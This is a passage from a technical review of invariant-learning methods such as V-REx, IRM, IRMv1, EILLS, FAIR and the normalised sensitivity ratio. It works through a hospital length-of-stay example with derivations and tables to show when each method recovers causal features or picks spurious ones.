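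| What rises | Equal risk requires | Lowest-risk predictor with equal risk | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | b2 = 0 | X1 | 1 |
| s1 and s2 | b1 = 1, b2 = 0 | X1 | 1 |
| sY | b2 = 1 | X2 | 1 |
| s1 and sY | b1 = 0, b2 = 1 | X2 | 1 |
| s1 | b1 + b2 = 1 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 |
| sY and s2 | b2 = 0 and b2 = 1 | none | – |
| All three | b2 = 0 and b2 = 1 | none | – |

Krueger and colleagues derive the same formula with general coefficients. They consider two cases, a change in s2 alone and a change in sY alone, and reach the same answers for both.

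When only the spread of severity changes, the equal-risk predictor is the ordinary least-squares mixture, so the V-REx penalty does not remove the billed days. When sY and s2 both rise, no linear predictor has equal risks. A very large λ then makes the gap between the risks as small as possible, giving weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and risks of 0.5 at A and 2 at B.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose severity is more varied at B but billing is more accurate there, with s1 rising from 1 to 2 and s2 falling from 2 to 1. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 at both hospitals, but the weights b1 = 0.5 and b2 = 0.25 give a risk of 0.75 at both, so V-REx ranks them above the causal predictor. The weights b1 = 1 and b2 = 0.25 give the same risks. Even though modularity holds, V-REx gives weight to an effect of Y and does not determine a unique predictor.

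### Equal noise in the outcome

The causal predictor's risk is sY, the variance of the noise in Y, so requiring equal risk can single out the cause only if sY is the same in every environment. If sY differs at all, the causal predictor fails the requirement. If only s1 changes along with sY, V-REx moves all the weight to billed days in the limit of large λ. This limit is the same for small and large differences in sY, but a smaller difference needs a larger λ to have much effect.

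This may be a reasonable forecast, since billed days alone have a risk of 1 at both hospitals, while severity alone has risks of 1 and 4. But it gets the causes backwards, and the output contains no warning of this, whereas ICP would reject every set.

When the noise is equal, Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients in a linear model if the environments include three different do-interventions on every feature. The proof takes the most downstream feature with a wrong coefficient and sets it to a value x. The risk is then quadratic in x, so at most two values can produce the required risk. For billed days the risk is

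(1 − b1)²·s1 + sY + b2²·x²

Setting X2 to 2 and to −2 gives the same risk, but a third value gives a different risk unless b2 = 0. The number of environments needed grows in proportion to the number of features. A second theorem covers nonlinear models, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the features.

In simulations with the linear models of Arjovsky and colleagues, V-REx did well when the noise in the effects of Y varied but badly when the noise in Y varied. In one setting, the mean squared error of its weights on the non-causal features was 0.008 in the first case and 19.2 in the second. IRM, which does not require equal noise, had errors of 0.001 and 0.1.

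Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for unequal noise by subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk. This reduced the error of 19.2 to 1.0 but raised the error of 0.008 to 1.4. The hospital example suggests why. The causal predictor's risk there is sY and the variance of Y is s1 + sY, so the corrected risk is −s1. The correction no longer requires equal noise in Y, but it does require severity to have the same variance in every environment.

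### Protection against covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues reply that equalising risk protects against *covariate shift*, which IRM may not do. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features that leaves the distribution of Y given all the features the same. Under such a shift, a flexible enough model can be optimal in every environment while using all the features, so it already meets IRM's requirement. V-REx can still change the model if the model's risk is higher in some environments than in others.

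In the linear example, covariate shift means a change in s1 alone, and V-REx offers no benefit there because ERM already has equal risks. V-REx can help with covariate shift only when the model is too simple or has too little data. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a model cannot tell short-stay patients from long-stay ones, so it can only choose how often to predict a short stay. Suppose both kinds of mistake count equally, and 90% of stays are short at one hospital and 80% at another. ERM then always predicts a short stay and is wrong 10% and 20% of the time. Only a coin flip has equal risks, and it is wrong 50% of the time everywhere. The coin flip makes fewer mistakes than ERM at a hospital where most stays are long, but many more at the original two.

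Covariate shift can also make V-REx worse. Suppose the noise in the stay has a variance of 1 for mild cases and 4 for severe ones, and that 20% of patients are severe at A and 50% at B. A model that predicts the correct average for each group has a risk of 1.6 at A and 2.5 at B. The risks become equal only if the model predicts as badly for mild cases as for severe ones, for example if its prediction for every mild case is 1.7 days off the correct average. Both risks are then 4. Modularity holds here, but Krueger and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems by assuming that the noise in Y is equally large for all values of the features. They acknowledge that V-REx does not distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise.

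Their experiments give the reply some support. They added covariate shift to Colored MNIST, where a handwritten digit's colour is a spurious feature, by making certain classes, digits or shades more common in one environment. V-REx beat IRM in all three versions at the standard settings. In a random search over 340 settings, IRM never beat chance under some of the strongest shifts, while V-REx did in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials. V-REx also beat IRM and ERM on two simulated robot-control tasks with spurious inputs, but on four standard image benchmarks the three methods were within 1.4 percentage points.

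### Noise in the measured features

Risks can also differ because some environments measure the features less accurately. If nurses at one hospital score severity carelessly, predictions from the recorded score will be worse there, even if true severity affects the stay in the same way. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, study this problem and propose a penalty called ICorr:

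average of R_e + λ·Var(Cov_e(prediction, Y))

Their name refers to correlation, but the quantity is a covariance, which stays the same if a feature gains noise unrelated to Y.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on a small problem in which the cause, the outcome and the spurious feature each equal 1 or −1. The outcome matches its cause 90% of the time, and the spurious feature matches the outcome 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. With accurate measurements and an infinite penalty, V-REx found the causal predictor, while IRMv1 relied on the spurious feature even more than ERM did. When they added different measurement noise in each environment, V-REx and IRMv1 both predicted zero for every case, while ICorr still found the causal predictor.

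Jin and colleagues prove that the desired predictor has the same covariance everywhere, but not that other predictors don't. In the hospital example the covariance is

(b1 + b2)·s1 + b2·sY

If only sY changes, equal covariance requires b2 = 0, so ICorr finds the cause where V-REx chooses the effect. If only s2 changes, the covariance is the same for every predictor, so ICorr reduces to ERM and keeps the billed days, which V-REx would remove. If s1 changes, even the causal predictor violates the condition, because the theory assumes that the causal feature has the same distribution in every environment. ICorr thus relaxes one requirement of V-REx but adds another. It also did only modestly better than guessing when one of the two Colored MNIST training environments was noisy. Its average accuracy on clean test images was 54%, compared with 43% for V-REx and 50% for guessing.

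### When equal risk identifies the causes

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, give conditions under which equal risk does recover the causal coefficients. Their method, NegDRO, applies the MM-REx objective to linear models. They assume that each environment adds its own disturbance to the equations of the features but not to that of Y, and that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment. Unlike ICP's guarantee for direct causes, theirs allows an unmeasured variable, such as age, to affect both severity and the stay.

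The main condition is that some of the environments can be divided into two groups such that, on a weighted average, the disturbances in one group are stronger than those in the other for every linear combination of the features. Strength means the average square, so both a shift in the mean and a larger variance count. The analyst doesn't need to know which environments belong to which group. If the condition holds, the causal predictor is the only linear predictor with equal risks across environments. Two environments can be enough, however many features there are.

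For example, the condition fails for three features and three environments if each environment disturbs a different feature equally strongly. Adding an undisturbed environment fixes this, because the average disturbance in the other three is stronger than in the new one in every direction. In the hospital example, the condition holds when s1 and s2 both rise, but not when one rises and the other falls.

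A weaker condition suffices if there are no hidden common causes and the disturbances to the direct effects of Y are uncorrelated with those to the other features. Then only the disturbances to the direct effects of Y need to become strictly stronger, as long as those to the other features do not become weaker in the same comparison. Several predictors may have equal risks across environments in this case, but the causal one has the lowest risk among them. This is why changing s2 alone is enough in the hospital example, but changing s1 alone is not.

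Negative weights make the objective non-convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues prove that, under the main condition, every point where gradient descent can stop is close to the causal coefficients if k and the sample are large. This is consistent with the hardness result of Gu and colleagues, which covers worst cases without such a condition. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Under the weaker condition, halving it takes 256 times as much.

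In simulations with four environments of 5,000 cases each, NegDRO's estimates stayed close to the causal coefficients with anything from 5 to 120 features. ICP reached the 30-minute time limit at 20 features. Another method that searches over sets was more accurate than NegDRO up to 20 features but reached the limit at 25. The simulations kept the assumption that the noise in Y is equally large in every environment, so they do not show how accurate NegDRO is when that assumption fails.

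### Comparing gradients

Other methods compare gradients, which measure how the risk responds to small changes in the model's weights. According to Jin and colleagues, IGA penalises differences between the environments' average gradients, while Fishr penalises differences between the environments in how much the gradients vary across individual cases, measured by their variance. Equal average gradients are harder to achieve by cancellation than equal risks, because each weight has its own gradient. When s1 rises and s2 falls in the hospital example, only the causal predictor satisfies IGA's requirement. But if only sY changes, IGA selects the billed days, as V-REx does. Fishr's requirement can exclude the causal predictor even when sY is constant, because the variance of that predictor's gradient for the severity weight is 4·s1·sY, which changes with the spread of severity. Jin and colleagues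 prove that measurement noise can also make the causal predictor violate both requirements.

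## Finding one predictor that is optimal everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a predictor that makes the best possible use of its information in every environment. While V-REx compares the size of the errors in each environment, IRM allows stays to be harder to predict at one hospital than at another, provided the best way of predicting them from that information is the same at both.

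### A problem with two levels

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts. A *representation* Φ turns the features into a summary, and a *classifier* w turns the summary into a prediction. (They use the word "classifier" even when the outcome is a number.) IRM then solves

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: in every environment e, w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄

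With squared error, the best classifier predicts the average of Y for each value of the summary. The constraint therefore requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in every environment where the value h occurs. This is weaker than ICP's condition, which requires the whole conditional distribution of Y to be the same.

In the hospital example with only the billing noise changing, s2 is 1 at A and 4 at B. If Φ passes on severity (X1) alone, the best classifier multiplies it by 1 at both hospitals, so the constraint holds. If Φ passes on billed days (X2), alone or together with severity, the best weights differ between A and B, so no single classifier is optimal at both.

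The problem is hard because it has one minimisation inside another. To check a single representation Φ, one must find the best classifier in each environment and see whether these classifiers agree. Any change to Φ changes every inner problem, so with a neural network one would have to retrain a classifier for each environment after every small update.

### Deriving IRMv1

IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty that is easy to compute. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the squared distance between w and each environment's own best classifier is a poor choice for this penalty. Suppose Φ outputs X1 and c·X2, and w uses only X1, with a weight of 1. At hospital A, where the best weights on X1 and X2 are both 0.5, the best weights on this representation are 0.5 and 0.5/c, so the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25/c². As c shrinks towards zero, the representation approaches the desired one but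 the distance grows without limit. It drops to zero only when c is exactly zero, so gradient descent cannot find that point.

The best linear classifier is also the one whose errors are uncorrelated with every component of Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far w is from meeting that condition:

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]·w − E[Φ·Y]‖²

In the same example this equals c², which falls smoothly to zero. It is a quarter of the squared gradient of the risk with respect to w.

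A loophole remains. Dividing Φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty a millionfold. The remedy is to fix w. For linear predictors and convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that fixing it at the number 1 is enough, because a vector of weights v comes from some representation with a shared optimal linear classifier exactly when v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment. The representation is then the whole predictor f, and the classifier is a dummy that multiplies it by 1. IRMv1 minimises

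Σ [R_e(f) + λ·(d/dw R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²]

With squared error the derivative is 2·E[f·(f − Y)]. It is zero when stretching or shrinking all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error in that environment. For the predictor b1·X1 + b2·X2, half the derivative is

(b1 + b2)(b1 + b2 − 1)·s1 + b2(b2 − 1)·sY + b2²·s2

A predictor that always returns zero satisfies the condition in every environment, and only the ordinary risk term counts against it, so training can get stuck near it. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands the penalty for a model with a single weight β and finds that, near zero, the penalty grows with β² times the average squared covariance between the feature and Y. Even a perfectly stable feature is therefore penalised until its weight is close to the best value. For the predictor b·X1 with s1 = 1, the penalty is 4b²(1 − b)², which is zero at b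 = 0 and b = 1 and positive in between. With λ = 100, gradient descent that starts from b = 0 and takes small steps stops at about 0.0025 instead of reaching the causal value of 1. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is non-convex and sensitive to its starting point.

### Noise in Y that differs between environments

The regression example in the original paper shows the main advantage of IRM over equal-risk methods. X1 and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X2 always has variance 1. The causal predictor X1 has risks of 10 and 20, so V-REx with a large λ rejects it in favour of X2, whose risk is 1 in both environments. ICP would also reject {X1}, because the residual variance changes.

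Yet the best multiplier for X1 is 1 in both environments, since noise in Y adds error without changing the slope. Half the derivative is now

[(b1 + b2)(b1 + b2 − 1) + b2(b2 − 1)]·σ² + b2²

and it can be zero for two values of σ² only if b2 = 0, which leaves b1 = 1 or b1 = 0. The causal predictor has the lower risk of the two, so IRM selects it.

The causal predictor is much less accurate than ERM, which gives X2 a weight of 15/16 and has a risk below 1 in both environments. At σ² = 10, the causal predictor would have a lower risk than this ERM predictor only if the variance of the noise in X2 rose above about 11.

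The table gives the lowest-risk predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty when the listed variances rise from 1 at hospital A to 4 at hospital B and the others stay at 1.

| What rises | Predictor IRMv1 approaches as λ grows |
|---|---|
| s2 | X1 |
| sY | X1 |
| s1 and sY | X1 |
| s1 and s2 | X1 |
| s1 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 |
| sY and s2 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 |
| All three | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 |

V-REx chooses X2 in the second and third rows. In the last three rows, the regression on both features has the same coefficients at A and B, so comparing them does not reveal that X2 is spurious. When sY and s2 rise together, the coefficients match only because both rise by the same factor. If s2 rose only to 2, IRMv1 would choose X1.

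### The linear identification theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with enough environments of sufficient variety, invariance in the training environments carries over to all others. They assume that

Y = Z1·γ + ε, with ε independent of Z1 and zero on average

where Z1 stands for the stable causes. The analyst sees X, a list of d numbers that mixes Z1 linearly with other variables Z2, and these may be correlated with both Z1 and ε. Some linear map must be able to recover Z1 from X. Unlike ICP, the theorem therefore covers data in which no single measured feature is a cause.

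For a linear representation of rank r, meaning one that keeps r independent combinations of the features, the environments must meet two conditions, together called *linear general position*:

- There are more than d − r + d/r of them.
- For every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

Under these conditions, if the same linear classifier on top of a representation is optimal in every training environment, that classifier is also optimal in every environment where the average of Y given its causes stays the same.

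Arjovsky and colleagues call the required number of environments pessimistic. Their simulations had 10 causes and 10 effects of Y, for which a representation of rank 10 requires more than 12 environments. With three environments, IRMv1 still estimated the causal and non-causal weights more accurately overall than ERM and ICP, including when a hidden variable affected the features and the outcome. The researchers conjecture that in many problems the averages can match across even two environments only if Φ isolates the causes, but they have no theorem for nonlinear representations.

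### A spurious predictor with no penalty

Variety matters more than the count, as a small change to the hospital example demonstrates. Let only sY differ between hospitals, keep s1 = 1, and make billing more accurate, with s2 = 0.16. Half the derivative is then

(b1 + b2)(b1 + b2 − 1) + b2(b2 − 1)·sY + 0.16·b2²

Since sY varies, b2 must be 0 or 1. Setting b2 = 0 gives the causal predictor and the zero predictor. Setting b2 = 1 gives b1² + b1 + 0.16 = 0, which has the solutions −0.2 and −0.8. So −0.2·X1 + X2 has zero penalty at every hospital, whatever its sY. Its error is 0.2·X1 minus the billing noise, with a variance of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The causal predictor's risk is sY, so the spurious predictor has a lower IRMv1 loss whenever sY averages more than 0.2.

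The full IRM constraint has the same problem as IRMv1. If the noise is Gaussian, the distribution of Y given the value of −0.2·X1 + X2 is the same at every hospital, with a mean equal to that value and a variance of 0.2. The predictor therefore satisfies the full IRM constraint, and its risk is also the same at every hospital.

Adding more hospitals that differ only in sY would not help. In the second condition of the theorem, any x whose second entry is 1 makes sY cancel, so every hospital contributes the same vector and the span has at most one dimension, when two are required. Suppose instead that we add a hospital with a different spread of severity, where s1 is 2 and sY is 1. The predictions there should be about 7% larger, so the penalty is no longer zero. Only the causal predictor and the zero predictor then satisfy the condition everywhere. A change in billing noise would work equally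 well, unless s1 and s2 changed in proportion.

### More spurious dimensions than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a general result about this kind of failure in classification. In their model the outcome is 1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the outcome in the same way in every environment, while the means and variances of the d_e spurious features differ between environments. The analyst sees a mixture of the two kinds of feature.

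If the mixture is linear and there are more than d_e environments, every linear representation that meets the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier excludes the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are d_e environments or fewer and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features meets the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM then returns a spurious predictor even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

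The construction combines spurious features so that their combined relationship to the outcome happens to match in all the training environments. Suppose two spurious features each have noise variance 1. For patients who return after discharge, their means are 2 and 1 at hospital A but 1 and 2 at hospital B, with the signs reversed for patients who do not return. Each feature is unstable, but at both hospitals their sum has the same variance and a mean of 3 for patients who return and −3 for those who do not. IRM and V-REx therefore both accept the sum. If both means were 2 at a third hospital, the sum would have a mean of 4 there, and no combination would match at all three.

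Rosenfeld and colleagues also criticise the original theorem for assuming that a representation has rank r without connecting that rank to what the objective selects, and for giving no lower bound on the number of environments needed. With 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions, the theorem requires more than 111 environments for a representation of rank 10. Their own result requires 101, and they prove that 100 are too few. Most studies have far fewer environments than either result requires.

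For nonlinear mixtures, they construct a predictor using a ball around the spurious means of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the cases there. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only invariant features, and outside them it behaves like ERM. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of radius, at most about 4 in a million training cases fall outside. The penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. In an environment whose spurious means are far from all the training ones, nearly every case falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlation is also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

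This proves that the objective cannot rule out such a predictor, but not that training a network would produce one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues identify a different problem, using an example with two binary features. Jin and colleagues later tested their covariance penalty on the same example. The cause X1 matches the outcome 90% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature X2 matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives the losses, which are half the expected squared error, and the predictions for X1 = 1.

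| Method | Prediction if X2 = 1 | Prediction if X2 = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies more heavily on the spurious feature as λ increases. The full IRM constraint requires the average outcome among cases with the same prediction to match across environments, which excludes the predictor in the last row. When X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, the average outcome is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all predictions together would reduce the loss. The predictor's value of 0.29 is too low in both environments and its value of 0.96 is slightly too high in both, so the errors cancel in the derivative.

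Adding more environments does not fix this, because Kamath and colleagues prove that in this family any two distinct environments already determine which predictors meet either condition everywhere. If X2 matches the outcome more than 72% of the time in every added environment, IRMv1 keeps choosing the same predictor, however many are added. The failure was milder in neural networks trained on an image version of the problem, where IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM but no worse.

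Even the full IRM constraint does not guarantee good predictions in new environments. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a fixed relationship to Y, but no invariant predictor can use both. IRM selects the feature with the lower training loss, but that feature may have the higher loss in a new environment where its spread is different.

Because of sampling error, no predictor is exactly invariant in finite data, so a very large λ can leave only the zero predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1 finds the right answer and changed each probability by at most half a percentage point. With unlimited λ, it then predicted zero for every case. They suggest that λ should grow with the sample size, but nobody has a principled rule for choosing it.

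### Similar environments and large networks

Large networks weaken the penalty in another way. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the training risks add up to at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the derivative can change. This is because a curve that never goes below zero and bends only gradually cannot be steep where it is close to zero. A network that fits the training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whatever features it uses. This is more likely to happen with spurious features when the environments are similar, because one spurious rule can then fit them all.

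Their remedy borrows the extrapolation idea behind V-REx. They square the derivative for each case before averaging, instead of averaging first:

J_e = E[(d/dw loss(w·f(X), Y) at w = 1)²]

This makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so negative weights can extrapolate it just as they extrapolate the risks in MM-REx. Of the two versions, mm-IRMv1 penalises the worst weighted combination of the J_e, and v-IRMv1 penalises the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance.

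In the hospital example, J_e for the causal predictor is 4·s1·sY, which is positive and varies with the spread of severity and the noise in Y. The new penalties therefore lose IRM's tolerance of unequal noise.

Yoshida and Slavakis tested them on a linear model with five causes and five effects of Y, in which one number e sets the scale of the noise in each environment. With e equal to 0.2 and 1, the mean squared error of the causal weights was 0.80 for IRMv1 and 0.22 for mm-IRMv1. With the more similar values 0.2 and 0.6, the errors were 1.42 and 1.01. All the true weights are 1, so ignoring the causes would give an error of 1. Extrapolation thus helped when the environments were moderately different, but when they were very similar the result was still no better than ignoring the causes. On four image data sets, v-IRMv1 raised the average accuracy of IRMv1 by about one percentage point.

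Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (2021), respond to Rosenfeld and colleagues with a different penalty, IRMv2. It measures how much extra risk each environment incurs by using the best classifier for the pooled data instead of the best one for that environment. In the construction with the balls, the representation varies so little in some directions that a badly wrong classifier has a tiny gradient. Excess risk is less sensitive to this lack of variation, but it is also small here because the construction differs from the causal predictor on very few training cases.

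Khezeli and colleagues prove that IRM with squared error, and hence IRMv2, recovers an invariant predictor in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, again when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. In synthetic tests, IRMv2 solved one classification problem on which the other methods did no better than guessing, but failed on another that IRMv1 solved. IRMv2 doesn't remove the counterexample with −0.2·X1 + X2, because the best multiplier for that combination is already 1 in every hospital.

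### Selecting features instead of combining them

That counterexample disappears if the method checks each feature separately. The errors of −0.2·X1 + X2 have a covariance of 0.2 with severity and 0.04 with billed days. IRMv1 adds these up using the predictor's own weights, and −0.2·0.2 + 1·0.04 is zero. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, propose, squares each covariance first:

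pooled squared error + γ · Σ (over features j with b_j ≠ 0) Σ (over environments e) E_e[(Y − prediction)·X_j]²

The penalty is zero only if the coefficients are best for the selected features in every environment. When only sY varies, this holds if severity is the only selected feature but not for any set that includes billed days, so EILLS selects severity if γ is large enough. Like IRM, EILLS allows the noise in Y to differ between environments.

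EILLS recovers the causal coefficients if every set of features that contains a spurious one has different best coefficients in at least two environments. A feature is spurious here if it is correlated with the noise in Y after averaging over the environments. Two environments can be enough to satisfy this condition, however many features there are. The condition resembles descendant activation, which matters for any method that looks for the most predictive invariant set. No condition like parent activation is necessary.

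The condition can also fail by coincidence. Fan and colleagues give an example that amounts to one hospital billing two units per day of stay and another billing half a unit. With the variances they use, the best multiplier for predicting length of stay from the bill is 0.4 at both hospitals, so the bill alone looks as invariant as severity. ICP would reject the bill because the residual variances differ (0.2 and 0.8), but a method that tolerates unequal noise cannot use that difference.

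Fan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a large enough γ, EILLS keeps every cause and drops every spurious feature with high probability. It may also keep harmless features, which an extra penalty on the number of features can remove. The required γ depends on how strong the spurious correlations are relative to how much they vary between environments. A standard example is a classifier that separates cows from camels but can exploit the background, because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. If this holds for 90% of animals in one environment and 60% in the other, a moderate γ is enough, but with 90% and 89%, EILLS would need a very large γ and much more data.

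These guarantees for EILLS require strong assumptions. The relationship between Y and its causes must be linear, and the causal interpretation requires that no hidden variable affects both. Finding the minimum is also difficult, because the penalty depends on which coefficients are exactly zero and the search must therefore cover sets of features. The hardness proof by Gu and colleagues applies to the worst cases. In practice, Fan and colleagues use a continuous approximation, which they tried with 70 features. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) extends the method to data with some missing outcomes and corrects for the bias that filling them in would cause.

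Focused adversarial invariance regularisation (FAIR) drops the linearity assumption. In the version that Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, analyse in most detail, one neural network g predicts Y, and another network f_e in each environment looks for patterns in the errors of g. Each f_e may use only the features that g uses. The penalty is the largest value that these networks can achieve for

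Σ E_e[(Y − g(X))·f_e(X) − f_e(X)²/2]

If the networks are flexible enough, this is half the average squared difference between g and the best prediction for that environment from the same features. It avoids the problem that Kamath and colleagues found, because errors for different kinds of cases can no longer cancel.

FAIR's identification condition is a nonlinear version of the one for EILLS. If adding a set of features to the true ones would bias a pooled regression, the average of Y given that set must differ between two environments. Under this condition and some technical ones, such as bounded features, the prediction error eventually shrinks as fast as if the analyst had known the right features. The theorem assumes that the minimax problem is solved exactly, but in practice training alternates gradient steps and approximates the choice of features.

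FAIR can select features that are not direct causes of Y. If the environments do not disturb the effects of Y, FAIR keeps those effects because they are stable and predictive. The selected set shrinks as the environments disturb more of them, and it equals the direct causes once the interventions reach enough of them. The FAIR paper calls the result "pragmatic" direct causes. This causal interpretation also requires that no environment intervenes on Y and that no hidden variable affects both Y and the features.

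EILLS and FAIR need fewer environments than IRM partly because their representations can only include or exclude each measured feature. They cannot treat a combination such as −0.2·X1 + X2 as a single feature, or use a sum of two unstable features that happens to be stable. This restriction suits a hospital table in which severity has its own column, but not photographs, where no single pixel is a cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for data like photographs.

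## Measuring how a trained model's sensitivity varies

ICP, V-REx and IRM all involve fitting new models. Vlontzos and colleagues propose the normalised sensitivity ratio (NSR) for an analyst who already has a trained model, such as the readmission model that did badly at the partner hospital, and wants to know which of its features are spurious. The analyst needs data from several environments and a way to run the model, but not the training code or the model's weights.

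### Computing the score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. Take a case from another environment e, replace its value of feature j with a random draw from the reference environment, leave the other features alone, and record how far the model's output moves.
3. Average these movements over many cases and draws. Vlontzos and colleagues call the result the causal sensitivity ratio (CSR), although it is an average and not a ratio.
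4. Repeat this for every environment except the reference, and divide the variance of the resulting numbers by their squared mean.

In symbols, with f for the model and x′_j for the replacement value:

CSR_j(e) = E_e |f(x with x_j replaced by x′_j) − f(x)|

NSR_j = Var_e[CSR_j(e)] / (mean_e[CSR_j(e)])²

A score near zero marks a feature as causal, and a clearly positive score marks it as spurious.

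Suppose three hospitals have the same mix of severity (X1) and the same noise variances, all equal to 1. Hospital A bills the true stay plus noise, B adds two days to every bill and C adds four. The model gives severity and billed days (X2) a weight of 0.5 each, and A is the reference. Two random patients differ in severity by 1.13 on average, whichever hospitals they come from, so replacing severity moves the output by 0.56 on average at both B and C. A bill from A differs by 2.57 days on average from a bill from B, and by 4.11 days from a bill from C.

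| Feature | CSR at B | CSR at C | Mean | Variance | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Billed days | 1.29 | 2.05 | 1.67 | 0.15 | 0.053 |

With 12 features, five environments and 50 draws per case, Vlontzos and colleagues ran the computation in under 30 seconds for a linear model and under three minutes for a random forest. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas that of ICP's search grows faster.

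### The identification theorem

The theorem assumes the following model, where X_C stands for the causes and X_S for the spurious features:

- X_C is Gaussian, with the same mean and covariance in every environment
- X_S = Γ·X_C + β_e + noise
- Y = w·X_C + noise

The matrix Γ relates the spurious features to the causes. Environment e shifts the mean of every spurious feature by β_e, and the list of these shifts is the *shift schedule*. The equation for Y is the same in every environment. Vlontzos and colleagues also assume that the distances |β_e − β_ref| from the reference are not all equal, that the trained model is linear with a non-zero weight on every feature, and that every cause varies. Under these assumptions, NSR is exactly zero for each cause and positive for each spurious feature.

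The proof is short. In a linear model, replacing x_j changes the output by the feature's weight times the difference between the two values. CSR_j(e) is therefore the size of the weight multiplied by δ_j(e), the average gap between a value from environment e and a value from the reference. The weight cancels when we divide the variance by the squared mean. For a cause with standard deviation σ, the gap is 2σ/√π in every environment, so its variance is zero. For a spurious feature with standard deviation σ at a distance a from the reference, the gap is

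δ(a) = (2σ/√π)·exp(−a²/4σ²) + a·erf(a/2σ)

where erf is the error function. The slope of this expression is erf(a/2σ), which is positive, so the gap grows with distance and unequal distances give a positive score.

In the assumed model, the spurious features depend on the causes but not on Y, so they add no information about Y once the causes are known. With unlimited data, ordinary regression on all the features would therefore give the spurious ones a weight of zero, a case the theorem excludes. In a finite sample, their weights differ from zero only by chance, and the score does not depend on how small those weights are. A model could still rely on such features if its training shrinks the weights, as ridge regression does, or if some cause is unmeasured. The proof also works for billed days, which do depend on Y, because it uses only the distribution of each feature.

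### What the score measures

For a linear model, the final formula contains neither the model's weights nor Y, so an analyst could compute it from the features alone. Vlontzos and colleagues present the cancellation as a strength because it exposes a spurious feature even if the model gives it little weight, and they describe the model as "merely a lens" on the features' distributions. But they set out to find which features the model relies on, and the score is the same whether a feature's weight is 0.001 or 10.

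The score also doesn't distinguish causes from other features whose distributions stay the same across environments. For example, patients' blood types would score zero if every hospital had the same mix. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the distribution of every non-causal feature shifts.

The day of the week in the readmission model violates that assumption if all the hospitals admit the same share of patients on each day. The hospitals differ in how the day relates to severity, but a linear model's score does not reflect that difference. NSR would therefore classify the day as causal, although Vlontzos and colleagues use it as their opening example of a spurious feature.

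The opposite error, mistaking a cause for a spurious feature, occurs when the cause shifts between environments. Modularity allows such shifts, but the NSR theorem does not. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that differences in case mix between hospitals would cause this error.

This measure can make a cause look more spurious than its effect when an experiment intervenes on the cause. Suppose that all three hospitals bill honestly, but an experimenter sends sicker patients to B and C, so that average severity is two days higher at B than at A and four days higher at C. Severity, the cause, then scores 0.097. The bills also rise by two and four days, but they vary more from patient to patient, so billed days, the effect, score only 0.053. ICP would return severity from the same data.

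ICP in turn identifies no causes in the setting of the NSR theorem. There, neither the distribution of the causes nor the equation for Y changes, so Y has the same distribution in every environment and the empty set passes ICP's test. ICP works only if the environments change the distribution of the causes, which NSR requires to stay fixed.

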